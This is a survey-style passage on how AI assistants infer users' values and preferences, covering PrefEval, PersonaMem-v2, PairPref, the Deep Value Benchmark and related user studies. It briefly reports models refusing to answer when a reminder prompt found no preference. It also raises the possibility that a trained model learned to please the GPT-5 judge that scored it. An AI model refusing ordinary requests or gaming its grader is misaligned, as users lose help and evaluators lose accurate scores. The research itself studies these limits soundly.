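VISTA infers values that a user has not mentioned from values they have stated directly. For example, if someone agrees that religion is important in their life, the system works out what such people tend to think about other matters. On the World Values Survey, the main direction in which VISTA steered the model ran from religious traditionalism to its opposite. The steered model's placement of new respondents along this direction correlated at 0.73 with their placement based on their own answers. Such a broad pattern is useful for predicting answers to the same survey. But an assistant that has seen only a user's ordinary requests has no direct statements of values to start from, so VISTA's success does not show that the assistant could infer values from those requests.

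The experiments tested VISTA on answers that respondents had already given in a long survey, so the results don't show how people would react to its questions. The steered model also answered as the person instead of advising them. Xu and colleagues note that general values predict everyday behaviour only weakly, and that it remains open whether an estimate from value questions would help with concrete dilemmas. They tested steering only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A current model would probably make better use of 130 answers in its prompt, which could remove VISTA's small lead on the survey. The method for choosing questions doesn't depend on the language model, so it is more likely to remain useful.

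### Asking instead of guessing

VISTA is limited to the questions in its questionnaire, but a language model can write its own, including questions about the decision at hand. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this *generative active task elicitation* and tested it with 388 people. GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It used open questions, yes-or-no questions or cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

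The yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in every domain, although the experiment was too small to confirm this for the moral question. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Part of the advantage seems to be that people describe their own preferences badly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Someone who writes that family comes first may likewise make exceptions that they notice only when faced with a concrete case.

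Models don't ask users enough questions by default. *PrefDisco* (2025) found that models asked an average of 1.42 questions when allowed five turns, and that 29% of their attempts to personalise suited the user worse than a generic answer. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, with an approach similar to VISTA's. Their system learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together, asks a new user up to five questions and infers the rest. Its responses matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. Most of the gain came from knowing which preferences go together. Adapting the questions to earlier replies reduced the number of questions by about one per conversation. The users were simulated, and their preferences were mostly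 about how to explain something, such as the level of detail.

Simulations leave out the effort real users spend answering questions, which depends on the kind of question. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared three ways of learning how people want an assistive robot to behave: a questionnaire, comparisons between pairs of robot settings, and free-form comments. Participants had completed only about 41 comparisons when they reached the 30-minute limit, and were severely fatigued. They found commenting much less burdensome. Methods that learn from individual choices need tiring comparisons like these.

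In the earlier example of the job offer, perfectly tailored advice scored 1 and a balanced answer 0.4, so learning the user's priority could add at most 0.6. If we subtract 0.1 for the effort of answering each question, VISTA's eight questions subtract 0.8, which is more than one piece of tailored advice could gain. Spread over 20 such decisions, that is 0.04 per decision. One direct question about the job and the partner would subtract only 0.1 and might settle the matter. A general questionnaire therefore makes sense only if the assistant will use the answers many times, and only while the user's values stay the same.

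*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) surveyed Americans and found that they mostly preferred getting a direct answer over being asked a question. They were most open to questions when they had asked for advice, described a dilemma or wanted help with creative work or research.

Asking people about their preferences can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, which asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Some of the assistant's answers broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen. For example, one recommended a lock that the user could fit without help, as they had just said they preferred, but it would take two weeks to arrive and the limit was one.

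People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood than those who had not. They also spent less time reading the response (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52% against 39%). They accepted more correct answers too (76% against 61%). That was partly reasonable, because those answers fitted their preferences, while the other group got options picked at random. But the faults were no less serious in the group that had answered questions. People were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than in a part it had not (43%). If an assistant asks whether career or family matters more, people might therefore check less carefully what it then says about the salary.

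Conversation may change the values the assistant is trying to learn. Li and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written a paragraph. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a more sensitive test, measuring the same people's values before and after the experiment. Some participants discussed a dilemma with a model, for five messages or until time ran out, while others only read a fixed response. Interacting with a model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. An assistant that stores what a user says during such a shift could give those concerns too much weight later.

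*Vision* (2026) proposes that users set a limit on how often an assistant may ask questions, and that the assistant weigh the value of an answer against the burden of asking. It also notes that inconsistent choices do not always call for more questions. Someone who favours the new job on Monday and staying put on Tuesday may be undecided, and the assistant could then suggest the option that is easiest to reverse, such as asking the current employer for six months' unpaid leave.

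## PrefEval and PersonaMem-v2: inferring preferences from conversations

An assistant that doesn't ask users about their preferences has to learn them from what users say while asking for help with other things. PrefEval and PersonaMem-v2 test this with long conversations that contain evidence of a preference and a later request that depends on that preference without repeating it.

### One preference in three forms

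Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced PrefEval in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* With help from language models, they wrote 1,000 pairs, each containing a preference and a request, on 20 everyday topics such as restaurants, cars and pets. They chose requests for which an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand, where many dishes contain peanuts. Between the preference and the request, they inserted up to about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) of unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations.

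Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items. For a user with a severe gluten intolerance, the forms are:

- **Explicit.** The user says that they strictly avoid restaurants serving food that contains gluten.
- **Choice.** The user asks for lunch options near the office. The assistant suggests a salad bar with many gluten-free choices, a sandwich shop, an Italian restaurant known for its pasta, and a pub with burgers and beer. The user picks the salad bar and says that the others don't work for them.
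- **Passing mention.** The user, a school librarian, discusses reading events for several turns. Along the way the user mentions liking places with a café that sells gluten-free snacks, because of a severe intolerance.

Zhao and colleagues call the last two forms implicit, but the passing mention states the preference plainly in a conversation about something else. The choice requires more inference, since someone cutting calories might also pick the salad bar. But the assistant in the prepared conversation replies that the salad bar is "a great gluten-free choice", so the model being tested can read the preference there instead of inferring it. Other items include fewer clues. In one, a user who dislikes pixel art picks the only one of four games without it, and neither the user nor the assistant says why.

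### Forgetting, failing to infer and failing to use

In the main test, the model writes a response, and Claude 3 Sonnet judges whether the response breaks the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and helps the user. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found errors in 5%.

Zhao and colleagues summarise their main result as adherence below 10% after ten turns for most models. This fits the implicit forms well, where the six main models averaged 6% to 11%, but the averages for explicit preferences were slightly higher, at 10% to 17%. They then added a sentence after the request, asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and answer consistently with the user's preference. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the preference after ten turns, without and with this reminder.

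| Model | Explicit | Choice | Passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13 / 99 | 7 / 91 | 7 / 93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 / 92 | 7 / 80 | 6 / 61 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15 / 93 | 7 / 76 | 10 / 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 / 90 | 8 / 69 | 11 / 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 / 85 | 6 / 67 | 6 / 57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12 / 46 | 8 / 50 | 8 / 21 |

A reminder that doesn't repeat the preference raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 13% to 99%, so the model already had the information and could act on it, but did not do so unprompted. With the reminder in place, the gaps between the three forms show how hard the preferences were to infer. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 6 to 8 points lower on the implicit forms than on the explicit one. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, scored 31 points lower on passing mentions, so it had trouble recognising them.

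Forgetting became important in much longer conversations. After 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet with the reminder followed only about 55% of preferences, whichever form they took. Finding the five earlier exchanges most similar to the request and showing them to the model again raised this to 66–70%.

All these models are old, and one of the newer ones Zhao and colleagues tested had already partly overcome the problem. On restaurant requests, o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, followed 50% of explicit preferences after ten turns without a reminder, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. With the reminder, it followed 98%, even after 300 turns.

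The reminder is only a partial remedy because it indicates to the model that a relevant preference exists. A developer could add it to every request, but many requests are unrelated to anything the user said earlier. Even on PrefEval, where there is always a preference to find, such prompts led models to invent preferences or refuse to answer because they could not find one.

### Clues left in everyday tasks

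*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the inference harder. Its 1,000 simulated users, created by GPT-5, have more than 20,000 preferences in total but rarely describe themselves. They ask a chatbot to polish an email, translate a message or explain a photograph, and the material happens to show what they eat, study or believe. Each preference appears in a conversation of two to six turns, and Jiang and colleagues joined these conversations into histories of 32,000 tokens. A longer version adds unrelated coding and mathematics to reach 128,000 tokens.

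The histories also contain deliberate traps, in which users change their minds, ask the chatbot to forget something, or paste in text that another person wrote.

The test has 5,000 questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, all four replies are reasonable but only one suits this user, so guessing would score 25%. In the open format, the model writes its own reply, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether it reflects the user's preference. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer correctly without the history. About 30% of the questions they generated passed all their checks.

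The GPT-5 variants scored between 40% and 55%. Cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing the irrelevant material did not significantly improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these models find it harder to interpret the clues than to find them. Models that reason before answering did well, which supports this conclusion. In PrefEval, by contrast, models mostly failed to act on preferences they could identify.

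### Falling back on the stereotype

Across the models Jiang and colleagues tested, average accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against the stereotype. When the clues are subtle, models apparently rely on stereotypes about people like the user.

A model can reasonably place some reliance on what similar users commonly prefer. Suppose that 80% of people in their seventies prefer a quiet holiday to an adventurous one, and a user of that age asks for help with an email about hiring climbing equipment. If people who prefer adventure are six times as likely to make that request, the odds of quiet against adventurous go from 4:1 to 4:6, and an adventurous holiday becomes the better guess, with a probability of 60%. With weak enough evidence, a quiet holiday would remain the better guess, and the model would be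 right to choose it even though this user prefers adventure.

A model that exaggerates the stereotype makes this mistake far more often. If it estimates that 95% of people in their seventies prefer quiet, it starts from odds of 19:1 and ends at 19:6, so it still recommends the quiet holiday, with a probability of 76%. The persona experiments found that models exaggerate stereotypes of social groups in this way. In PersonaMem-v2, the history is supposed to contain enough evidence to identify the right answer, so at least some of the 16-point drop is probably a real fault rather than an unavoidable result of guessing.

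GPT-5 labelled which preferences were stereotypical. It generated a preference for a persona, then was given the preference alone and predicted who would hold it. If the prediction resembled the persona, the preference counted as stereotypical. The labels therefore reflect GPT-5's associations between preferences and social groups, which the other OpenAI models in the test may well share.

Models did even worse at separating the user's preferences from other people's. For example, a user who asks for a translation of a friend's message about a steakhouse may be a vegetarian. Accuracy was 17.5%, although it varied a lot between models.

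### Training a model to keep notes

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 further questions about users who do not appear in the test. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. One version of the model read the whole history before answering. The other worked from notes:

1. Divide the history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens.
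2. After each chunk, have the model rewrite its notes on the user, which may not exceed 2,048 tokens.
3. After the last chunk, show the model the request and the notes, without the history.

In symbols,

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁) and ŷ = f(M_T, q)

where f is the model, Cᵢ the current chunk, Mᵢ the notes after reading it, M_T the final notes, q the request and ŷ the response. The model writes the notes before it sees the request, so it has to anticipate which facts will matter. Training rewards the whole sequence of notes when the final answer is right.

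With the full history, the trained model scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on open answers, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for the much larger GPT-5-Chat. With notes instead, it scored 55.2% and 60.7%, and read a sixteenth as much text when it answered. The notes are in plain English, so a user could check and correct them, as with the saved memories in some commercial assistants.

The open-answer gain may be partly an artefact. GPT-5-Chat supplied the rewards for open answers in training and also scored them in the test, so the model could have learned to write the kind of answer GPT-5-Chat scores highly. The multiple-choice gain avoids this problem. But GPT-5 wrote the conversations for both training and testing, so the model may have learned how GPT-5 tends to hide clues, which would help less with real users.

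### Scores in late 2026

The highest recent score on the implicit questions of PersonaMem-v2 also comes from a small trained model. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes LGM, a system that turns each past exchange into a vector instead of a written note. LGM breaks each vector down into a few active "concepts", links the request to the past exchanges that share its concepts, and passes the result to the language model as 16 soft tokens. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 62.9% on histories of 32,000 tokens and 51.9% on those of 128,000.

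Ke and colleagues report a 7.7-point lead over the written notes, but they seem to compare different formats. They describe their own answers as free-form, while the 55.2% they cite for the notes is the multiple-choice score. Against the notes' 60.7% on free-form answers, the lead would be 2.2 points. They took their GPT-5 scores from the 2025 paper, so the comparison does not show how today's largest models would do on these questions.

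A newer benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), covers a user's activity across several platforms and includes recommending content as well as answering questions. Another, *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), starts from real users' daily records and adds synthetic events around them. The table lists the main results.

| Test | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2, multiple choice, 32,000 tokens | GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% |
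| PersonaMem-v2, multiple choice, 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B with written notes | 55.2% |
| PersonaMem-v2, implicit questions, 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B with LGM | 62.9% |
| *PersonaMem-v3*, personalised chatbot replies | GPT-5.5 with full history | 46.6% |
| *PersonaMem-v3*, personalised chatbot replies | GPT-5.5 with written memory | 57.7% |
| *JARVIS-Bench*, implicit preferences | Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.0% |
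| *JARVIS-Bench*, implicit preferences | GPT-6.1-Sol | 72.9% |

The three tests differ in difficulty, so the rise from 45.6% to 72.9% does not measure progress. It is safer to say that small models trained on this kind of question score about 17 points higher than GPT-5-Chat on PersonaMem-v2, and that the strongest general models still miss more than a quarter of implicit preferences on a test with real users' records. Newer models do not always score higher either. On *JARVIS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.5%, Opus 4.8 59.9% and Opus 5.5 69.5%.

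Recent scores on PrefEval depend heavily on how the model was prepared. LGM, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 78.5% on explicit and 81.4% on implicit preferences, while the same model reading the raw conversation scored about 31% on both. In *MemFold*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on a different benchmark and then tested them on PrefEval preferences that are mentioned in passing. Their best result was 19.9%, and most of the methods they compared scored between 8% and 14%. The two studies used different questions and judges, but training on the test's format probably explains much of the difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) goes further and trains a separate model for each of the three forms. A high score after such training shows that a model can learn to look for a buried preference, but not that an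 assistant will do so without being prompted.

### When a known preference should not count

A model could score perfectly on PrefEval by applying every preference it finds, because each request was written to involve one. In real use, a user can still hold a preference that shouldn't shape a particular response. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the user's preference and request stay the same and only the circumstances change.

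In one pair, the assistant's memory records that the user thinks food isn't worth ordering unless it numbs the mouth. In both situations, the user asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In the first, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference should guide the first answer but not the second.

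Models first chose from four prepared replies: one that follows the preference, one that departs from it and says so, one that departs from it without comment, and one about something else. They then wrote their own answers to the same requests. A model succeeds on a pair only if it gets both situations right, and choosing at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. The table gives results for four of the eight models.

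| Model | Chose correctly in both | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most models could recognise a suitable reply but rarely wrote one. In another pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the ordinary drip coffee when selecting from the four replies, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

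Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models that a preference can be true without applying to the case. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers 54.0% of the time, down from 71.0%, and its success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing between prepared replies, seven of the eight models also became less likely to follow the preference where they should have. Filtering memories by relevance would not help much, since the preference for spicy food is relevant to a restaurant order in both situations. When Lu and colleagues tested such a filter, it marked the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

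The scoring of written answers was probably somewhat too harsh. A model judged them and counted any implicit reliance on the preference in the second situation as failure. A mild soup with chilli oil on the side for the user might fail, even though both diners would be happy with it. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one dish for eating alone and another for sharing, but such an answer can be sensible when the assistant is unsure. Still, the memory clearly had a strong influence. Models' answers matched the preference in the second situation 65% to 84% of the time with it and 7% to 16% of the time without it.

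Models tested on PrefEval ignored preferences buried in a conversation. A developer who fixes this by storing every preference and reminding the model of it may cause the problem found in PairPref, where models overused preferences listed in their instructions. Stored preferences can also narrow a response even when it meets all of the user's requests. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for most of the user profiles it examined, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out many useful recommendations that it gave without a profile.

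### Tastes, values and undecided users

Most items in these benchmarks concern tastes, habits or physical needs. In one PrefEval item, a user refuses to drive anything but an electric car because of environmental concerns, and later asks for a luxury car. The model can pass just by remembering that the car must be electric. PrefEval does not test whether the model treats the environmental concern as a value, which would mean taking it into account elsewhere, such as when the same user asks how to travel to a wedding abroad. A model can also succeed by matching surface features of what a user liked.

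The averages also count every preference equally, although recommending peanuts to someone with an allergy is dangerous and recommending a game with pixel art to someone who dislikes it is just a nuisance. Without a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet followed 3.5% of explicit dietary preferences after ten turns, one of its lowest scores on any topic. In PersonaMem-v2, models were least accurate on physical health and medical matters, at 32.9%. An assistant could ask whether the user has any allergies before answering, but PrefEval's judge would probably mark a reply that only asked a question as unhelpful, and a multiple-choice test doesn't let the assistant ask one.

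There is also a correct answer about what each simulated user in PersonaMem-v2 prefers, because GPT-5 assigned the preference before writing conversations that reveal it. A real person may have no settled preference, like the user who favours the new job one day and staying put the next. A model trained on PersonaMem-v2 would have learned to treat one of those remarks as revealing what the user really wants.

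## The Deep Value Benchmark: does the model infer the value or the style?

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses choices in which the option that resembles what a user liked before differs from the option that fits why they liked it. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that understood the patient's wish to make their own decisions would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that noticed only the specialty would recommend family doctors, including ones who explain nothing.

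### One trial

The benchmark combines 11 values with 20 pairs of surface features. Six are moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as avoiding harm and correcting past wrongs. The other five values come from Schwartz and include tradition and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). The surface features are ways an AI agent might behave, such as using formal or informal language.

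In each trial, a model reads about a user who has repeatedly chosen between two AI agents and predicts the user's next choice. In the trial that Ashkinaze and colleagues print in full, the user wants an agent for legal work. The first example offers one agent that organises tasks to avoid pitfalls and regularly reports its progress, and another that looks for mistakes in past decisions and reports only when necessary. The user picks the first agent and makes the same kind of choice in three more examples. The test question then swaps the reporting habits.

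| | One agent | The other agent | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | Avoids harm, frequent updates | Corrects past errors, few updates | Avoids harm, frequent updates |
| Test question | Avoids harm, few updates | Corrects past errors, frequent updates | For the model to predict |

If the user was choosing by value, they should now pick the agent that avoids harm. If they were choosing by reporting habits, they should pick the other one. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of test questions on which the model predicts the choice that fits the value:

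rate = (1/K) Σ 1[predictionᵢ = (v₁, s₂)]

Here K is the number of test questions, v₁ the value in the options the user chose, and s₂ the surface feature in the options the user rejected. The bracket equals 1 when the prediction matches and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score about 0.50, and always following the surface feature would score 0. A very low rate therefore means that the model generalised from the examples by surface feature rather than by value.

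### Nine models, all below chance

Ashkinaze and colleagues wrote ten test questions for each of 400 combinations of values, features and fields of work. They put each question to nine models after 4, 20 or 40 examples, and got 104,725 usable responses. Overall, the models followed the value 30% of the time and the surface feature 70% of the time.

The table also shows two variations, which Ashkinaze and colleagues ran on a sample of 1,302 questions. In one, the model wrote a 50-word rationale before answering. In the other, they prompted it to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences.

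| Model | Standard prompt | Reasoning first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
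| All nine | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

More examples did not help. The rate was 0.31 with 4 examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the larger model did better in two of the five comparisons within a model family.

Reasoning before answering lowered the rate, perhaps because the rationales often mentioned the surface features. This finding may not apply to current models, which can reason for far more than 50 words.

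The rate varied more by value, from 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism down to its lowest levels for honesty and self-improvement. Pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average, compared with the 58% expected if each model chose independently at a rate of 0.30. The content of the questions therefore seems to have influenced the models in similar ways. They followed a value more often if they rated it as distinct from other values, and less often if they rated it as widely held. A user's preference for an agent that respects religious customs probably stands out, while preferences for avoiding harm and for correcting errors can sound alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

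### Is inference the bottleneck?

Before testing the models, Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials with crowdworkers. Twenty-eight people rated whether pairs of features or values differed in a shallow or a deep way. Excluding neutral ratings, their judgments matched the intended labels 91% of the time for the features kept in the benchmark. Another 20 people learned which of two values a user ranked higher, then predicted which of two agents the user would choose. They picked the agent with the higher-ranked value in 91% of 200 trials.

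In a third check, 21 people received descriptions of the value and surface feature each agent was supposed to have, and matched these descriptions to the agents with 98% accuracy. This is weaker evidence that the values were recognisable, because people could have relied on the surface features alone.

Models did the last two tasks as well as people, with 95% and 99% accuracy, so they could recognise a value in a description and use a stated value to predict a choice. The main test used the same kind of descriptions, but the models had to infer the value from the user's choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with this inference. The small effect of the instruction supports this conclusion, since telling a model to follow the user's values helps little if it has not inferred them.

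But when the models were told the user's value, they had no examples suggesting that the user also liked a surface feature. In the main test, they may have inferred the value and still given the surface feature more weight. A better test would state the value, show the same examples and then present the swapped options. If the models still followed the surface feature, the problem would be how they used the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not run this test.

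The printed trial also shows that a value and a surface feature can be hard to separate. In one example, the chosen agent sends frequent updates so that the user stays informed "to prevent potential issues". A reader could reasonably conclude that this user values being kept informed, or sees updates as a way to avoid harm. In the test, the agent that sends frequent updates also looks for potential errors in the legal team's communications, which could prevent harm, so it is not obviously a mistake to predict that the user would choose this agent.

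### What forty matching choices can show

Even with perfectly clear descriptions, the examples would not reveal which prediction is right. Suppose that a user's liking for an agent has two parts: a, how strongly they prefer its value to the other agent's, and b, how strongly they prefer its surface feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula that VISTA also uses, the probabilities are

P(the recorded choice in an example) = σ(a + b)

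P(the choice that fits the value at the test) = σ(a − b)

where σ converts a difference in liking into a probability. The examples depend on the sum of a and b, but the test depends on the difference between them. Three invented users show the problem.

| What matters more to the user | a | b | Makes the recorded choice | Follows the value at the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
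| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| The surface feature | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |

All three would almost always make the same choices as the user in the examples. Forty such choices therefore leave the odds between them unchanged, just as repeated remarks about the higher salary did in the job example. Even an ideal reasoner would not improve from 4 to 40 examples, so a model's lack of improvement is not a sign of poor learning. The benchmark mostly measures a model's assumptions about people before it is given the examples.

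*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a condition called *latent positivity* that would make the two parts separable. Every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always appear together, no amount of data can separate their effects. One choice between swapped options would therefore help far more than another 40 between matching ones. If the first and third users in the table were equally likely, seeing the user choose by value once between swapped options would raise the probability of the first to 88%.

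Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect pairing of value and feature is a "worst-case" scenario. In real conversations, some choices will separate the two, but it may be a long time before one appears. If one choice in 20 separates them, a user who has judged seven pairs of responses (the median for Chatbot Arena users in the SynthesizeMe study) has a 70% chance of never having faced such a choice. Users can also create the pairing themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and tend to prefer such answers.

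### The assumption that would favour the value

Without swapped examples, a model can favour the value only by assuming that people usually care more about values than about surface features (a > b). If four in five users were like the first in the table and the rest were like the third, the user would follow the value in 73% of test choices, so a model should predict the option that matches the value.

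The assumption is plausible when one agent avoids harm and the other merely uses the user's preferred tone. It is less plausible for self-improvement, which the benchmark defines as the agent improving itself. Many people might reasonably care more about how often the agent interrupts them, so the low rate for self-improvement could partly reflect good judgment. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not give people the main prediction task, so there is no human rate to compare with 0.30.

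An assistant may also have a practical reason to favour the value, even if the value is not the likelier explanation. Suppose that ignoring a value the user cares about does five times as much damage as ignoring a preferred reporting habit. An assistant choosing an agent for the user should then follow the value whenever the probability that it matters more is above 1/6. But this reasoning applies to choosing an agent for the user, and the benchmark's prompt asked the model to predict which agent the user would choose.

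Models do not always favour surface features. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used a similar design with two versions of GPT-3. They showed each model 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested it on texts in which those features predicted different labels. Both versions usually classified reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length or final punctuation. On question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original model tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning.

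Training can therefore change which explanation a model favours, but a prompt may not do so easily. Si and colleagues found that the instruction-trained model kept relying on the sentiment of the reviews even when instructions or further examples pointed to punctuation. In the Deep Value Benchmark, where models tended to favour style over value, an instruction also had little effect.

### People do not always act on their values

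The benchmark's scoring also assumes that people choose according to their values. Ashkinaze and colleagues base their idea of a deep value on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. Someone may want to put avoiding harm first but still hire the agent that sends reassuring updates every hour. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values do not always guide choices, and that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. They suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more useful than the rates themselves.

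If people sometimes choose against their values, even swapped examples cannot fully reveal what those values are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as

π = p(R)

where R is what the person wants, p is the way they turn wants into actions, including any biases, and π is what they would do in every possible situation. An observer sees at most π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some p connects the two.

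A user might always hire the agent that sends frequent updates, whatever the agent's values. The user may want to be kept informed, may want to work undisturbed but consistently choose the wrong agent, or may want neither and choose out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so swapping the options would show that updates drive the user's choices, but not whether the user wants them.

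An observer also cannot solve the problem by picking the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations like the last two can be at least as simple as a realistic account of a person's wants and biases. The observer needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which observed behaviour alone cannot supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. A model could assume, for example, that a choice the user later regrets was probably a mistake. The proof shows that a model needs some assumption of this kind however much behaviour it has seen, but not that inferring values is hopeless in practice.

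### Newer models and related tests

The nine models in the benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models, so it is unclear whether the rate of 0.30 still holds. Recent studies have tested related abilities.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models detect changes in a user's preferences over a long history. On questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly 28.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Retrieving selected conversations instead of showing the whole history did not improve either score, and the models failed to infer the change even when they had every relevant conversation. This task involves no conflict between a value and a surface feature, so the scores don't show how these models would do on the Deep Value Benchmark. They suggest that some recent models still have trouble with inference from indirect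 evidence.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests more directly whether a model has understood the reason for a preference. The models it tested, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse when they had to apply a preference to a kind of situation the user had not mentioned than when the request matched the original preference. A reminder to consider the user's preferences helped, so some of the models could generalise a preference but did not do so without the reminder.

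In the Deep Value Benchmark, both explanations fit the examples equally well. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports a similar error when a better explanation was available. Models saw people choose, for instance, 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", two invented currencies. The people had taken the larger amount, but the models then favoured options in the chosen currency. The effect was nearly as strong as when people had preferred one currency (0.72 versus 0.82 standard deviations), although it weakened as following the supposed preference became more costly. GPT-4o's written responses attributed a currency preference to people every time. GPT-4o is also one of the nine models in the Deep Value Benchmark, and this result makes it less likely that the ambiguous examples alone explain its low rate there.

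The same confusion occurs with records of real behaviour. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to make recommendations sometimes treated a film's release year as part of the user's taste. A user who had watched several films from a narrow range of years might get recommendations only from that period. If the system never recommends older or newer films, the user's later choices cannot correct the mistake.

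## Survey profiles and chat histories compared by the people they describe

Benchmarks score a model's estimate of someone's values against an answer fixed in advance, but researchers can also test an assistant by asking the person concerned. Two studies from 2026 did this with information from a questionnaire and from conversation. In the first, a small study, people judged answers that a model wrote in their name. In the second, which was much larger, participants took advice from a model for five days and reported how it affected them.

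### Four answers in one person's name

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, recruited 20 people in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities, through their own networks. The participants chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 and told to act like a good friend, sending it an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire of 57 portraits and wrote three questions they would ask to decide whether somebody would suit them as a friend.

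The chats were probably more revealing than ordinary requests to an assistant. Before each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the earlier messages and wrote a plan for Day, and one version of its instructions included questions about the person's core motivations, fears and values. Day's basic instructions did not mention values, though, and Yun and colleagues describe the conversations as casual.

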